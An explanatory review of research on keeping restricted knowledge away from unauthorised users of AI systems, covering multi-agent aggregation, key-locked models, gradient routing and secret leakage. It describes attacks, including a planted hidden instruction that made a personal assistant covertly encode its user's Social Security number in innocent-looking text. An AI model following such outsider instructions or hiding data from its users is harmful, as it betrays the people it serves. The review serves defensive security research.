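Some systems use a central program to question several assistants, each with its own documents. *Talk to Right Specialists* (2025) found that such groups consistently outperformed a single assistant. The program chooses which assistants to question, combines their replies, simplifies the question and repeats until it has an answer. The assistants are not supposed to reveal their raw documents.

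This division stops each assistant from reading the others' documents, but the central program receives all the replies. If three assistants hold A, B and C, a user who may question the central program can get the whole recipe without access to any of the three collections. To prevent this, the central program has to apply the user's own permissions to every assistant it consults.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what such a system would need, including permissions applied at every retrieval, enforceable rules about aggregation, and a record that lets investigators trace every later result of an improper access, but it doesn't propose a design. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) includes a test in which a fourth agent combines the results of three working agents, to measure whether information the three should withhold reappears in the combination. Like Sun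 and colleagues, the paper also points out that a controller that receives identical information about an authorised and an unauthorised use must treat them alike. Inside an organisation, the information that distinguishes the two uses exists, and the system only has to deliver it to the point where the agent acts.

### Locking knowledge inside a model

Limiting retrieval to what the user may read protects only information that is not in the model's weights. Wybitul considered separate models for each group of users, which could protect knowledge in the weights but would soon become impractical. If a developer could grant or withhold ten subjects independently, it might need 1,024 models, one for each combination.

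Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, instead trained one model to reveal some of its knowledge only when given a secret key. The key is a string of ten random *tokens* (words or parts of words) that authorised users place before their question. The model learned to prefer a detailed answer to questions about the restricted knowledge when the key was present, and a refusal when it wasn't.

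The researchers tried this on three small models with two kinds of locked knowledge, medicine and a set of facts about invented writers. They first taught the models the facts about the writers, so that the answers couldn't have come from anywhere else. Locking the medical knowledge barely affected general ability. Llama 3's score on one broad exam fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

Each model answered fewer than 1 per cent of the locked medical questions without the key. The facts about writers were harder to lock, which the published averages partly hide because most of the test questions were open to everyone. There were 400 locked questions without the key and 4,000 questions that the model should have answered, including the same 400 with the key. Llama 3 answered 95.30 per cent of the 4,000, or 3,812, and these made up 98.88 per cent of all its answers. The number it should have refused but answered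 was therefore

3,812 ÷ 0.9888 − 3,812 ≈ 43.

The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Locked questions answered without the key | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 of 400 (17 per cent) | 103 of 4,000 (2.6 per cent) |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 of 400 (1 per cent) | 77 of 4,000 (1.9 per cent) |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 400 (11 per cent) | 188 of 4,000 (4.7 per cent) |

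Yet when Liu and colleagues tried random wrong keys, the models refused every locked question. That is hard to reconcile with the table, unless a wrong key makes the models more cautious than no key.

Liu and colleagues also didn't test indirect questions about a locked subject, which a decomposer would ask instead of guessing the key. Their results therefore don't show whether someone could work out a locked answer from several open ones. All authorised users shared a single key, which, like John Walker's key lists, would open everything for anyone who copied it.

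A later design, LOCKET, puts the restricted knowledge in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model. A key determines which adapter the model uses. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) reports that this greatly reduced leaks of personal data from emails, court cases and reviews when the key was missing or wrong. But LOCKET doesn't control what each adapter has learned, and its developers left to future work any protection against attackers who adapt to the system. *Permit* (2026) criticises designs with only two levels of access, because organisations usually have many roles and ranks.

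*Gradient routing* would separate the knowledge during training. A gradient is the set of adjustments to a model's weights computed from a training example. Wybitul proposes first removing the restricted subjects from a model, then training a new model on the first model's answers and giving the new model an added module for each subject. Examples about viruses, for instance, would change only the virus module. When a question activated that module, a separate program would check the user's permission and stop the answer if the user lacked it. An attacker who avoided activating the module would lose access to the knowledge in it. Wybitul describes the combined method as entirely theoretical, so there are no results for direct or indirect questions.

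*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. Even if a developer restricted access to the bakery's complete recipe, the oven temperature would probably remain in the part of the model that answers everyone's questions about bread.

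### Secrets that leak through harmless answers

An assistant can leak a secret from its current context without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to infer the secret from the replies.

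Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked every two-digit secret in the test, and Opus leaked 82 per cent of four-digit secrets. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41 per cent of digits correct, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable when secrets had four or more digits.

The likely cause is that a model told to protect a number avoids using it. Suppose a model picks two-digit numbers at random, from 00 to 99, but never picks the secret. After m picks, the average number of other values that haven't appeared is

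99 × 0.99ᵐ.

After 100 picks this is about 36, but after 1,000 it is 0.004, so the only number still missing is almost certainly the secret. Real models don't choose numbers so evenly, so the attacker first has to study the same model with secrets they already know.

For Opus, the share of digits recovered rose from 5 per cent with a short instruction to 64 per cent with a long, emphatic one. Other numbers in the same context didn't leak, which also suggests that the instruction caused the leak. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked it more, but this pattern came mostly from the gap between the two resistant models and the other six.

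Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer from an assistant's routine writing whether its memory contained particular facts about its user, such as a health condition. Their method's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 for a judge that only looked for the fact in the text. The test covered only one user's profile.

In their most realistic test, they planted hidden instructions that made a personal assistant encode its user's nine-digit Social Security number in an innocent-looking feature of its text. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. That attack worked only if the assistant followed an outsider's instructions, whereas the attacks on random numbers used only ordinary requests.

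The ordinary requests worked only if the attacker knew which model was in use and how long the secret was, and if the instruction named the protected value. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing. Nobody has shown that the method can recover a paragraph of a secret report. Still, the results are a good reason to check permissions before a document reaches the model, since instructing the model not to reveal it may not be enough.

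### Where session isolation protects

Session isolation works when the secret exists only in one user's session. Suppose the bakery's owner pastes an unpublished recipe into a chat service to have it translated. A stranger with a thousand accounts can't recover the recipe by splitting a question across them, because neither the stranger's sessions nor the model's weights contain any part of it.

This protection lasts only while the recipe stays in her session. If the provider later trains a model on her conversation, every user of that model may be able to ask about the recipe. An assistant that remembers the recipe in other conversations also needs a rule about who else is present.

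*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) gives such a rule for an assistant that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. Each remembered item keeps the list of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The item may enter a later conversation only if

people present now ⊆ people on the item's list,

meaning that everyone now present was there at the time. Suppose the assistant has one item from a group chat with Alice and Bob, another from a private chat with Alice, and a third that is public:

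| Remembered item | Group chat with Alice and Bob | Private chat with Bob | Chat with someone it can't identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the group chat | Yes | Yes | No |
| From the chat with Alice | No | No | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system checks whether the user may read an item before passing it to the model, so Bob can't extract Alice's secret by asking clever questions. This requires the system to identify the user correctly. If Bob borrows Alice's phone and writes from her account, the rule will let him read everything the assistant has stored from its conversations with her.
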